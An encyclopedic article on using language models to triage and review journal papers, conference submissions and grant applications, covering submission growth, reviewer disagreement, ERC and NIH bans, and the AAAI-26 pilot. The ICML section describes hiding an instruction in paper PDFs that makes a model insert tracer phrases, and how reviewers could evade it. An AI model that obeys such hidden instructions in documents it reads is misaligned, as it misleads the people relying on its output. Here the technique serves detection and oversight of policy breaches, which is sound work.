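# Language models as screeners of journal submissions, grant applications and manuscripts

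## Where language models enter the screening of manuscripts and applications

Academic journals, conferences, research funders and book publishers receive more work than they can publish or fund, so they have to decide what goes forward. A screener is a person or system that makes this decision or helps to make it. For most of the history of publishing, screeners were editors, office staff and outside experts. Some institutions now also use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from very large amounts of text and write new text in response to instructions. A model can list the sections missing from a manuscript, critique it, score it or recommend rejection.

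Research is screened mainly through peer review, in which experts in the author's field read the work and advise on whether to publish or fund it. In *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues say that reviewers should check that conclusions follow from the evidence, catch errors and fraud, and treat authors fairly and promptly. Reviewers' verdicts also affect who gets hired, promoted and funded. Because full review is slow, many institutions begin with triage, a quick first sort to choose which submissions receive it. A desk rejection is a rejection by an editor or a funder's staff before outside reviewers see the submission.

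### Why institutions are turning to models

The immediate reason for using language models in screening is the volume of submissions. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI-26), one of the largest in computer science, drew nearly 29,000 submissions, about double the year before, according to *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026). *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 30,000 initial submissions, of which 22,977 went to full review. The conference needed over 28,000 committee members to handle them. Submissions to NeurIPS, another of the field's main conferences, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

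Submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) have grown even faster. ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting. Hiemstra (2026) wrote on social media that there were about 60,000 for 2027, more than in all earlier years combined.

Funders face the same problem. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of biomedical research, considers grants in three council rounds a year. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports that in September 2026 more than 35,000 applications were already under review for the January 2027 round, with small-business applications still to come. The previous record was 33,640. In the social sciences, *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Bhargava, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to the journal *Management Science* rose 22% between 2024 and 2025, from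 4,710 to 5,735. *AI in Peer Review* (Dase, Colin-Arce and colleagues) cites a 42% increase at *Organization Science*.

Bhargava and colleagues attribute much of the growth to AI tools that let authors write faster. The supply of reviewers has not kept up. ICLR found that about 20% of submissions to its 2026 conference had no author on its list of reviewers, so these papers increased the reviewing load without contributing reviewers. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite an older study of five Elsevier journals in which the share of invited reviewers who agreed to review fell from 43.6% in 2010 to 30.9% in 2017.

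When a journal is already near its capacity, even a modest rise in submissions can greatly lengthen the wait for a decision. Bhargava and colleagues show this with a standard result from queueing theory. If a journal can process μ manuscripts a month and λ arrive, the expected time to a decision is 1/(μ − λ) months. For a journal that can process 100, a 10% rise in arrivals from 90 to 99 makes the expected time ten times as long. The model is simplified (it assumes a single round of review and a fixed stock of reviewer hours), but it explains why an editor who coped for years can suddenly fall behind. The journal must then let authors wait or spend less time on each paper and make less accurate decisions.

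### Who decides at each stage

When a researcher sends a paper to a journal, an editor looks at it first and may desk-reject it. Otherwise the editor asks a few experts for reports. Bhargava and colleagues treat each report as a noisy signal of the paper's quality, which is more precise when the reviewer is more skilled or spends more time on it. The reviewers only make recommendations, and a deciding editor combines the signals to accept or reject the paper.

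Large computer-science conferences work to a fixed calendar and divide decisions among several levels of organizers. For its 2027 conference, AAAI plans to give each paper two reviews by people and one by a language model in a first phase. A senior program committee member, supervised by an area chair and the program chairs, then decides whether the paper proceeds. If a paper is rejected at this stage, its authors get no chance to reply (AAAI, 2026). The remaining papers get further reviews, their authors respond, and the senior member recommends a final decision.

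At NIH, three assigned reviewers write critiques of each application, and a committee of scientists meets to discuss the stronger ones. The committee usually discusses about half, but NIH has cut the share to 30–35% in most meetings to cope with the volume. The committee triages the rest by vote into a middle group, "competitive but not discussed", which can still receive money, and a bottom group that it considers uncompetitive. An advisory council then gives a second opinion, and the leaders of the relevant NIH institute decide what to fund.

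Book publishing has less formal procedures. A novel usually reaches a large publishing house through a literary agent, who has already turned down many others. An assistant or freelance reader may write a report on it. An acquiring editor decides whether to argue for the book, and a group that includes sales and marketing staff commonly meets to decide whether to make an offer. University presses also seek reports from outside scholars and approval from an academic board.

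A model could be used at any of these points, but its influence is greatest at the start. If one of a conference paper's four reviews contains a mistaken comment, the other three and the discussion can correct it, whereas a mistake in triage may go uncorrected because nobody else will read the submission.

### Five jobs for a model

Arguments about "AI review" often treat tasks with very different risks as if they were the same. The most modest task is checking formal requirements, such as length, anonymity and a complete reference list. Software did some of this long before language models. Porsdam Mann and colleagues mention Turnitin, a plagiarism detector that dates from 1998, and Statcheck, which looks for errors in reported statistics. Language models can extend such checks to faults that are hard to specify in advance. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists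 ICLR 2027 submissions whose tables still contained notes marking the results as simulated placeholders to be replaced with real measurements. Shah found them with an automated search, then checked the matches by hand and discarded many as ambiguous. An editor who used a similar search to reject papers would need to check the matches in the same way.

Detecting machine-written text is a separate task from judging whether its content is sound. In 2026 the NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, restricted authors' use of AI. After running a detection model and several analyses of its likely errors, NeurIPS announced the desk rejection of 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, and asked for evidence of substantial human engagement in 123 more. Editors can also question the people who submit papers. At the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR),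 an editor-in-chief did this for ten papers that were about to be desk-rejected. TMLR reports that most of the submitters could not answer basic or technical questions about the research.

A model can also write an advisory review for the people who make the decision. AAAI-26 attached one, without a score or recommendation, to every paper in full review. In July 2026, TMLR began an experiment in which each submission gets one model-written review that covers only soundness, meaning whether the evidence supports the claims. Human reviewers still assess the rest.

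Scoring or ranking goes further, since a number lets an editor compare hundreds of submissions without reading anything about them. The editor may use the ranking only to decide what to read first. In rejection, the last of the five jobs, the model's output stops a submission and no person reviews the case. Ranking can come very close to this. An editor who receives 1,000 submissions and reads only the 300 that a model ranks highest has let the model reject the other 700, even if the journal's policy doesn't call it rejection.

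Some uses of language models in peer review are not screening. ICLR offered authors private feedback from a Google tool before the 2027 deadline, and *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) promised that reviewers would never see it. Reviewers' own use of models is harder to classify. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes an experiment at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference with more than 24,000 papers, that banned some reviewers from using language models at all. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said they had used one anyway. An institution that has never adopted a model may therefore still receive reviews written with the help of one.

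### How a model produces a score

Screening with a language model starts with written instructions. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) prompts three models to act as ICLR 2026 reviewers. The prompt includes the conference's own advice to consider what the paper sets out to do, be mindful of potential biases, and ask whether the work convincingly demonstrates new, relevant and impactful knowledge.

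A scoring guide names the criteria and sets the scale. In a study led by Verma, six OpenAI models reviewed 137 anonymised manuscripts from the 2017 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The researchers took the instructions directly from the association's guidelines for human reviewers, and the models scored each manuscript from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, including originality, impact and overall recommendation. More elaborate systems divide up the work. The one at AAAI-26 checked for a different kind of weakness in each of five stages before writing a review.

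One run is rarely enough, because a language model chooses each fragment of its answer partly at random, so the same manuscript can get a 6 on one run and a 7 on the next. Verma's study collected three reviews of each manuscript for every setting of the models. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a test of AI agents on open research problems, had two model judges grade the same 52 submissions four times each to measure how often all four verdicts agreed. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, describes a University of Auckland study in which the steadiest model gave identical scores in ten runs for only 56.5% of ICLR conference papers. Ten identical scores is a demanding standard, since a paper that gets nine 6s and one 5 fails it. Averaging the runs removes much of this random variation.

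Averaging, however, does not correct a model that is consistently generous or severe. Four of the six models in Verma's study accepted nearly every manuscript, and the other two accepted about two thirds, although the real conference had accepted less than a quarter. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) compares six models on one set of 150 papers, at an average cost of 5.8 cents a review. A model called Haiku gave an average rating of 3.95, a borderline reject, while another, called Jev, gave an average of 8.43, close to an accept.

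A raw score of 7 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model gave it. The usual remedy is to rank the submissions from highest to lowest score and keep only the order. A lenient model and a severe one can then produce the same ranking. The drawback is that every batch then has a bottom third, even if all its submissions are excellent.

### Measuring agreement with rank correlation

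Rank correlation measures how closely two judges agree on the order of submissions, on a scale from −1 to 1. Identical orders give 1, exactly opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give a value near 0. In the following invented example, a panel of experts and a model have each scored five grant applications out of ten.

| Application | Experts' score | Model's score | Experts' rank | Model's rank | Difference squared |
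|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8.6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 8.9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 8.4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 8.0 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 8.2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The most common version, Spearman's, is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Here S is 4 and n is 5, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. That is high, even though the model gave application E an 8.2 and the experts gave it a 2, because rank correlation does not measure the model's leniency.

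A high correlation between the experts' and the model's rankings can also conceal disagreement about which applications to fund. Suppose the correlation is 0.8, and the experts rank application A first and B second, while the model reverses them. If the funder has money for two applications, the experts and the model choose the same two. If it has money for only one, the experts choose A and the model chooses B. Interpreting the correlation therefore requires knowing where the cut-off falls.

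Language models vary widely in how closely their scores agree with those of human reviewers. On 50 ICLR papers, *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports a rank correlation with the average human score of 0.60 for one model and −0.02 for another.

### How often human reviewers disagree

Whether 0.60 is good depends on how well people agree with each other. The best-known evidence comes from two experiments at NeurIPS. In 2014 the program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results for the 166 papers that completed the process. Both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the remaining 43, or 25.9%. One committee accepted 43 papers in all and the other 44, so each rejected about half of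 the papers the other accepted.

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference had grown more than fivefold, and reported the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). The committees did not know which papers were also being reviewed by another committee. They disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23.0%). Again, about half of the accepted papers (50.6%) would have been rejected by the other committee, while only 14.9% of the rejected papers would have been accepted.

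Two committees that each accepted 22.7% of papers at random would be expected to disagree on 35.1% of them (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). The real committees disagreed about a third less often. Some of their disagreements were close calls. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted a borderline acceptance as consistent with a rejection, and a borderline rejection as consistent with an acceptance, disagreement fell to 16.0%. Disagreement was severe over the top papers. The committees picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentation, and only three were on both lists.

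Cortes and Lawrence trace the problem to the reviewers' scores. They split each score into a part shared by reviewers of the same paper, a part reflecting the reviewer's general harshness, and a part specific to that reviewer's opinion of that paper. With general harshness removed, the shared and personal parts had almost equal variances (1.28 and 1.27). This predicts a correlation of about 0.50 between two committees' scores, and the observed correlation was 0.55. As a rough standard, a model whose scores correlated at 0.55 with one committee's would match that committee about as well as the second committee did. An editor who insists on 0.9 is asking for much closer agreement than the two committees reached.

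Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly and still choose badly, for example if both chose papers by the number of references. They also looked up citations seven years later and found no significant relation between reviewers' scores and citations among accepted papers. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, higher scores did go with more citations. Citations are a flawed measure of worth, but the pattern fits the 2021 finding that committees agree more about what to reject than about what to accept.

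Journals do not appear to do better than these machine-learning conferences, which have their own habits and very large pools of reviewers. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite an average kappa of about 0.17 among journal reviewers, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also describe a 1998 experiment in which researchers deliberately put eight errors into a manuscript to see whether reviewers would find them. The reviewers found two on average, and 16% found none.

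### What editorial values are

Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness, and some from reviewers wanting different things from a paper. An institution can settle part of these differences in advance by setting its editorial values, which are the criteria it states, the weight it gives to each, and the errors it most wants to avoid.

Criteria are the easiest part to find because most institutions publish them. AAAI asks reviewers to assess significance, novelty, soundness, relevance to its community and clarity. Institutions often leave the weights vague, though many decisions depend on them. Suppose one paper scores 5 for novelty and 3 for soundness, and another scores 3 and 5. A journal that weights novelty at 70% and soundness at 30% rates the papers 4.4 and 3.6, while one that reverses the weights rates them 3.6 and 4.4. Institutions also change their weights. TMLR announced in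 August 2026 that clear writing would count for more, and AAAI's track on social impact puts the importance of the problem and the fit of the method ahead of technical novelty alone.

If the instructions don't specify how much each criterion counts, a model will still produce a score, weighting the criteria according to whatever its training has favoured. Verma found that the OpenAI models in the study strongly emphasised benevolence and tolerance for other people's views. These are good qualities in a chatbot, but they may partly explain why nearly everything passed when a model refereed submissions to a conference that rejects three papers in four.

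Errors are the part of screening that institutions most rarely write down. A screener can send a weak submission forward, which wastes reviewers' time and may put bad work into print, or it can make a false rejection, turning away a submission that the institution's own experts would have sent forward. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. The 2021 NeurIPS experiment shows how much can depend on which kind an institution chooses to reduce. Its chairs decided to accept a paper sent to two committees if either recommended it, unless someone found a fatal flaw. At least one committee recommended 302 of the 882 papers. If the chairs had worried more about weak papers than false rejections and required both committees to agree, the same reviews would have let through 99.

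## The view that models must not judge submissions

Some funders and journals hold that a language model should have no part in judging a submission, however good its judgement may be. One of the clearest statements of this view comes from the European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research for the European Union. *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), the ERC's short guidelines for panel members and remote reviewers, sets out two principles. Non-delegation forbids reviewers to hand the understanding or judging of a submission to a model, and confidentiality forbids them to send any part of a proposal to an outside AI system.

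The ERC had banned all outside help with evaluation for the same two reasons. The March 2026 guidelines keep those reasons but allow reviewers to use AI to find background information and improve their language.

### How ERC applies its principles

ERC answers nine questions that a reviewer might ask. The table gives the main answers separately for public tools, such as ChatGPT, and secure ones, such as a model that runs on the reviewer's own computer.

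| What the reviewer wants from the model | Public online tool | Secure tool |
|---|---|---|
| A summary to save reading time | No | No |
| An assessment of the method or novelty | No | No |
| A first draft of the review, to edit later | No | No |
| A check for important points the review has missed | No | No |
| Full paragraphs made from the reviewer's own bullet points | No | Yes, if they add no new judgements |
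| Better grammar, or a translation of the review | Yes, if the reviewer enters no personal information or proposal text and asks for no arguments | Yes, if the reviewer asks for no arguments |
| Background information on the topic | Yes, without entering proposal text | Yes |

The ban on summaries from a secure tool shows how the two principles differ. A reviewer who runs a model on a personal computer discloses nothing, so confidentiality is no reason to object. The ERC objects because understanding the whole proposal is a core part of the reviewer's task, and a reviewer who relies on a summary is no longer evaluating the work as the applicant described it. Every summary leaves things out, and choosing what to leave out means judging what matters. Suppose a proposal for a clinical study mentions once that the team expects to lose a third of its patients before the final measurements. An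 expert might see that this ruins the statistics. If the summary omits that sentence, a reviewer who relies on the summary will miss the problem, and people who read the review won't know that the reviewer never saw it.

Polishing a review is different from judging a proposal because the reviewer has already read the proposal and reached a verdict, and the model changes only the wording. Turning bullet points into paragraphs is closer to judging. The model could expand the note "small sample" into a claim that the small sample undermines the main conclusion, which is harsher than what the reviewer wrote. The ERC therefore forbids such additions and says it would rather receive the bullet points, since the content of a review matters more than its presentation.

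In its strictest form, this view bars even a reviewer who has read the proposal and written the review from asking a model to check the review for gaps. The ERC takes this position because it considers deciding what is important to be part of judging. It gives up help that could be useful to keep the whole judgement with the reviewer. In the 1998 experiment with deliberate errors, reviewers found on average only two of the eight. A model that pointed out a third error would have helped the journal, and also the authors if they could fix it.

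### The argument behind the rules

The case for rules like the ERC's has four premises. Authors and applicants have a right to a judgement by an expert who is accountable for it. A model cannot be accountable. Judging a piece of work includes reading it in full, so an expert who leaves the reading to a model has not judged it. Unpublished work must not leak. If all four are true, reviewers may use models for wording and background, but not to understand or evaluate the work.

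The right to an expert's judgement rests partly on fairness, because researchers review other people's work and expect the same attention in return. One reviewer who answered Dudík's ICML 2026 survey hoped that reviewers would read the paper and form their own opinion, and thought it only fair to do the same for others. A possible objection is that authors care more about getting the right decision than about who makes it. An applicant with an excellent proposal might prefer an accurate model to a tired professor. Authors also seem willing to give up part of the right. ICML let authors insist that their reviewers use no model, and authors did so for 29.4% of papers. Other authors accepted reviewers who might use one for limited help, though ICML did not ask them to accept a model's verdict.

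Supporters of the view disagree about whether better models would change anything. Among the ICML reviewers who had not used a model and explained why, 21.5% distrusted its ability to do the work, an objection that weakens as models improve. A smaller group, 11.8%, thought that peer review belonged to peers whatever a model could do, so evidence that a model ranks papers accurately would not answer their objection. This second group's share was 22.0% among area chairs, the senior researchers who supervise reviewers.

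An accountable reviewer must be able to explain a judgement and must face consequences for carelessness. A conference can bar a negligent reviewer, but it has no comparable way to punish a model. Critics reply that the person who signs the review can answer for it. ICML partly takes this position by holding reviewers responsible for everything in their reviews, whichever tools they use. Some respondents to its survey thought that a review remained the reviewer's own if the reviewer could defend every claim in it, but others insisted that the analysis itself must come from the reviewer.

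The stricter position has the stronger argument here. A reviewer who can defend every criticism a model suggested may still not know that the list omits the paper's worst fault. Reviewers must also decide how much each fault matters, and they can adopt the model's weighting without noticing. One ICML respondent admitted that a model had perhaps sometimes influenced the final verdict, but 82.6% of those who had used a model said they stood behind every substantive claim in their reviews.

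The premise about reading is easier to accept than to apply. ICML expects reviewers to read the body of a paper but not necessarily its appendices. Its more permissive policy forbids them to ask a model for a summary but lets them ask it clarifying questions about the paper. ICML thus accepts help with understanding, whereas ERC treats giving a model the task of understanding as a violation. ICML's distinction is reasonable, because a reviewer who asks what a symbol in an equation means is still reading the paper, and may read it better as a result. Some reviewers no doubt skim papers without any help from a model, but their failure to do the job is no reason to redefine it.

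Confidentiality is the least controversial premise. *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), which reports a discussion among journal editors, points out that reviewers handle manuscripts that do not belong to them. Confidentiality is also the easiest requirement to meet. Even the ERC lets reviewers upload proposals to a university's internal system if the contract rules out storage by the provider, use for training and unauthorised access, though the ban on delegation still applies.

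Conversely, a reviewer can delegate a judgement without revealing confidential details. In Science|Business' *AI has a place in research, but not in evaluation*, ERC president Maria Leptin gave the example of a reviewer who describes a project in general terms and asks a model how original it is. Confidentiality rules would not clearly forbid this, so an institution that wants experts to make the judgements needs a separate rule.

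### What NIH and the journals require

NIH relies much more heavily on confidentiality. Its current rule, set out in *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023), bars reviewers from using language models or other generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. Reviewers and members of NIH's advisory councils must sign an agreement to comply. NIH may make an exception for technology that a reviewer needs for accessibility, provided the reviewer tells the official in charge before using it.

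Library Learning Space (2023) links the ban to a letter from Siegle, a researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, and colleagues, warning NIH that letting ChatGPT write grant reviews would set "a dangerous precedent". Two weeks after the NIH ban, the Australian Research Council introduced its own after learning of reviews that ChatGPT had apparently written. Other funders are less strict. The Swiss National Science Foundation's *New guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence in peer reviews* let reviewers use AI to polish their text and search the literature if they disclose it.

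NIH bans reviewers from using AI tools on the grounds that users have no guarantee of where their data will go. That reason doesn't justify the whole ban, which also covers models that run on a reviewer's own computer and need not send data anywhere. The ERC's principle that reviewers must not delegate their evaluation justifies banning those models too.

Journal Metrics describes a study from late 2024, which found that 78 of the top 100 medical journals had issued guidance on AI in peer review. Of these, 46 prohibited its use and 32 allowed it under conditions. According to AJMC (2024), 96% of the journals with a ban gave confidentiality as a reason.

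Those counts are now largely out of date because journals have been revising their rules quickly. In a 2026 article in *Learned Publishing*, Wang and Gong found that 24.5% of high-impact journals revised their policies on AI in peer review between March and August 2025, according to Journal Metrics. They also found that humanities and social science journals are more likely than science journals to lack guidance for reviewers, according to the Open Scholarship Policy Observatory.

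A more recent count comes from *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, whose researchers read the policies of 111 leading venues in May 2026.

| Policy on reviewers' use of AI | Medical journals (48) | AI conferences (63) |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 28 (58%) | 13 (21%) |
| Partly allowed | 18 (38%) | 32 (51%) |
| No policy | 1 | 17 (27%) |
| Venue runs its own AI reviews | 1 | 1 |

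The researchers attribute the difference to medicine's longer-established system of publication ethics, particularly the shared recommendations that most medical journals subscribe to. The 21% figure understates the share of AI conferences that reject delegation, because many venues that allow some use of models still forbid the kinds that most concern the ERC. Of the 18 medical journals that gave partial permission, 15 prohibited uploading the manuscript. Dudík's study separately examined policies, mainly at computer-science conferences, and found that all of them stressed that reviewers must form their own judgement. The human-computer interaction conference CHI and the journal *Nature*, for instance, allow only help with language. Venues disagree more about which uses count as delegating judgement than about whether reviewers may delegate it.

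### How often reviewers use models anyway

The most widely quoted estimate of machine-written reviewing is for ICLR 2026, whose reviewers wrote their reports in autumn 2025. Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who had submitted a paper, suspected that some of its reviews were machine-written and asked for help on social media. Pangram, which sells software for detecting such text, then scanned all 19,490 submissions and 75,800 reviews, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). Pangram classified 15,899 of the reviews, or 21%, as fully machine-written and found some AI involvement in more than half.

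Pangram tested its detector on reviews from ICLR 2022, written before ChatGPT existed, and the detector classified none of them as fully machine-written. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), a paper from outside the company, found 58 cases in which authors had accused an ICLR 2026 reviewer of submitting a machine-written review. Pangram had flagged 50 of those reviews. This is a fairly easy test, since authors tend to complain about blatant cases, such as reviews that cite nonexistent papers.

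A rival detector gives a much lower figure. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares the two on reviews of about 600 ICLR papers. Pangram's detector labelled 24% of the reviews fully machine-written, and the rival labelled 5%. The two were closer on the share written without a model (44% and 34%, respectively). They differed mainly over whether a model had written the remaining reviews or only refined them, and non-delegation depends on that distinction. ERC's rule could permit a review that an expert thought through and a model put into better English, but a detector examines only the finished text and cannot establish who did the thinking.

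ICLR allowed reviewers to use models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result, so the 21% also doesn't measure how many reviewers broke a ban. Better evidence on bans comes from ICML 2026, which told every reviewer which rules to follow and then looked for violations.

### ICML's two policies and its penalties

ICML divided its reviewers between two policies. Policy A prohibited any use of language models. Policy B allowed reviewers to use one to help understand a paper, explore related work and polish the review, but not to identify strengths and weaknesses, draft the review or suggest questions for the authors. ICML recommends that reviewers write their summary, criticisms and verdict without the model, then return to it only to improve the wording. Policy B therefore also forbids reviewers to delegate their evaluation, though it is looser than the ERC's rule.

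ICML tried to respect both sides' wishes. Authors who insisted on Policy A had to be willing to follow it when they reviewed others' papers. Among reviewers, 16.2% preferred Policy A, 33.9% preferred Policy B, and the rest would accept either. ICML never assigned Policy A to anyone who had insisted on Policy B, so every reviewer under Policy A's ban had agreed to it.

To detect violations, the organisers hid an instruction in each paper's PDF, readable by a model but invisible to a person, to include two phrases in the review. They drew each pair at random from a dictionary of 170,000 phrases, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion. If a reviewer uploaded the paper and pasted the model's answer into the review form, the phrases would usually appear there. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only mentioning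 it. ICML puts the probability of even one false match among all the Policy A reviews at 1 in 10,000.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method caught 795 reviews by 506 people. ICML deleted the reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because the method had flagged more than half of their reviews. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were serving because they had submitted papers, and ICML rejected 497 of those papers, about 2% of all submissions. The penalties were severe and also affected co-authors who had no part in the reviews. Agarwal and colleagues say they were judging only the breach of a rule that the reviewers had accepted, not the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

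The organisers did not expect to catch every reviewer who used a model. The method was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, and a reviewer could defeat it by removing the instruction or rewriting the model's answer. It identified fewer than 5% of the reviewers under Policy A, whereas 22.5% of survey respondents admitted using a model.

Reviewers under Policy B complied no better. In the survey, 36.5% of them admitted at least one prohibited use. Nearly a quarter had asked a model for feedback, questions or unusual cases to raise, 16.2% had used one to draft an outline or part of the review, and 14.8% had used one to identify the paper's strengths or weaknesses. They commonly blamed their workload or said they had not known what was allowed. Since fewer than one in ten of those eligible answered the survey, and ICML's top-rated reviewers were overrepresented, the true rates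 could be higher or lower.

Many reviewers broke the ban, but it still influenced others. ICML randomly assigned one of the two policies to some of the reviewers who would accept either, which allows a fair comparison. In a sample of their reviews, Pangram's detector classified 48.2% as human-written under the ban, compared with 35.4% under Policy B.

The choice of policy had almost no effect on which papers were accepted. Among papers whose authors allowed either policy, ICML moved a randomly chosen tenth to Policy A. It accepted 27.0% of these and 26.5% of the others, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. The result doesn't support the argument that models should be banned completely because limited help from them distorts decisions. It provides little evidence about delegation, however, because both policies prohibited it.

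### Whether a rule that is hard to enforce still binds

Critics of bans argue that they lead reviewers to conceal their use of models. *Beyond Detection* (2026) points out that overloaded reviewers have a strong reason to seek help, so a ban may simply teach them to hide it. It recommends that venues distinguish support from judgement and have reviewers mark on a short checklist which kinds of help they used. Some of ICML's respondents complained that unenforceable restrictions "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". Others favoured a complete ban because they expected reviewers to go beyond whatever use was permitted.

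However, a duty can still apply when it is hard to enforce. Journals have long expected reviewers to keep manuscripts confidential, and reviewers are still bound by this even though editors cannot check whether they describe a manuscript to a colleague. Many people also follow rules that nobody can enforce. Among the ICML reviewers who had not used a model and explained why, 61.7% cited the policy. PREreview, a website where researchers publish reviews of new papers, relies largely on this kind of good faith. *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* (Sansing, 2026) explains that the site expects people to write all reviews and wants any use of AI to be clear, but does not want its policy to be punitive.

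This reply works better for reviewers than for institutions. A reviewer can keep a promise to judge a proposal personally, but a funder that promises expert judgement cannot easily check that applicants received it. Digital Watch's *European ombudsman opens probe into AI use in EU funding reviews* describes a Polish company that was refused support by the European Innovation Council, a technology funder, and alleged that the outside experts had relied on AI. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no grounds to reopen the case but began a wider inquiry into transparency and safeguards.

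Institutions also have to make it possible to fulfil the duty. If a conference assigns more papers than its reviewers can read properly, some will neglect the reading and others will have a model do it, whatever they have signed. ICML's respondents most often proposed giving each reviewer fewer papers and matching them more closely to the reviewer's expertise. With submissions rising, that requires more reviewers, fewer submissions or less human attention to each one. NIH has so far rationed attention by having its committees discuss fewer applications.

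## The view that models may advise while people decide

Some people take a position between a ban and full automation: a model may read and criticise a submission if people make every decision and know which advice came from the model. They argue first that human reviewers miss a lot, as the 1998 experiment with deliberate errors showed. A model can search a manuscript in minutes for less than a dollar, and an editor still signs the decision.

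The view is most persuasive for errors that are slow to find but quick to check. Suppose a medical paper says that 412 patients took part, but the groups in its main table add up to 398. Three reviewers may miss the discrepancy, but once a model points it out, any of them can check it in a minute. A reviewer who confirms the error can then answer for the criticism, and one who finds that the model miscounted has lost only that minute.

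The argument is weaker for a comment such as "the contribution is incremental". To check such a comment, a reviewer must know the field well enough to have made the judgement unaided. A reviewer who does not can only trust the comment or ignore it, and trusting it comes close to the delegation that the ERC forbids.

### How the AAAI-26 pilot worked

The largest test of advisory review so far took place at AAAI-26. When AAAI (2025) announced the pilot, it promised that the model would give no ratings, replace no reviewers and make no decisions. AAAI's ordinary rules are stricter for human reviewers, who may use tools to improve the wording of a review but not to generate its content. The two policies are compatible because everyone could see that the pilot's reviews came from a model, whereas a reviewer who pastes in a model's text presents it as an expert's opinion.

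Biswas and colleagues, who built the system, first converted each PDF into text that preserved its equations and tables, because the model had misread these when given only the PDF. OpenAI's GPT-5 then examined the paper in five stages: its story (the problem, the claimed gap in earlier work and whether the evidence supported the main claim), presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to test calculations and search the web for related published work. Finally, it drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and revised it.

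The system produced reviews of all 22,977 papers in less than a day. Each review cost under $1, and OpenAI covered the total by donating credits. The organisers put 30% of the papers through the five stages and inspected the results before processing the rest.

OpenAI agreed not to store the papers, and AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) says that the system checked for hidden instructions and other attempts to manipulate it. The organisers kept their prompts secret so that authors could not tailor papers to them. A second model searched the finished reviews for offensive language, signs of bias and clues to the authors' identities, and people read the reviews it flagged. The organisers also checked 1,356 citations in 100 reviews for invented references and found one mistake, a real paper attributed to the wrong venue.

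When people saw the model's review mattered as much as these checks. According to AAAI's instructions, reviewers saw it only after submitting their own. Senior committee members and area chairs saw it as soon as it was ready, and read it with two human reviews before deciding which papers would enter the second phase. Authors whose papers advanced could respond to the model's review, but those rejected in the first phase received it with the rejection, too late to correct any mistakes in it.

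### What authors and committee members thought of the reviews

AAAI invited authors and committee members to rate reviews written by people and by the model, and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about a review on a scale from −2 to 2. The model's reviews did better on six of nine criteria. The table gives the model's five largest advantages and its three disadvantages.

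| Quality of the review | Model's lead over human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifies technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raises points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggests useful improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggests useful improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Is thorough | +0.48 |
| Avoids wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoids technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
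| Avoids overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

53.9% of respondents found the model's reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Authors liked them more than committee members did, possibly because the model's reviews had no scores, while human reviews had scores that could get a paper rejected. Respondents chose to take part, so their opinions may not be typical.

The written comments fit the distinction between criticisms that are easy to check and those that are not. Respondents most often praised the model for turning criticisms into specific revisions, and most often complained that it judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that it had found problems a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught.

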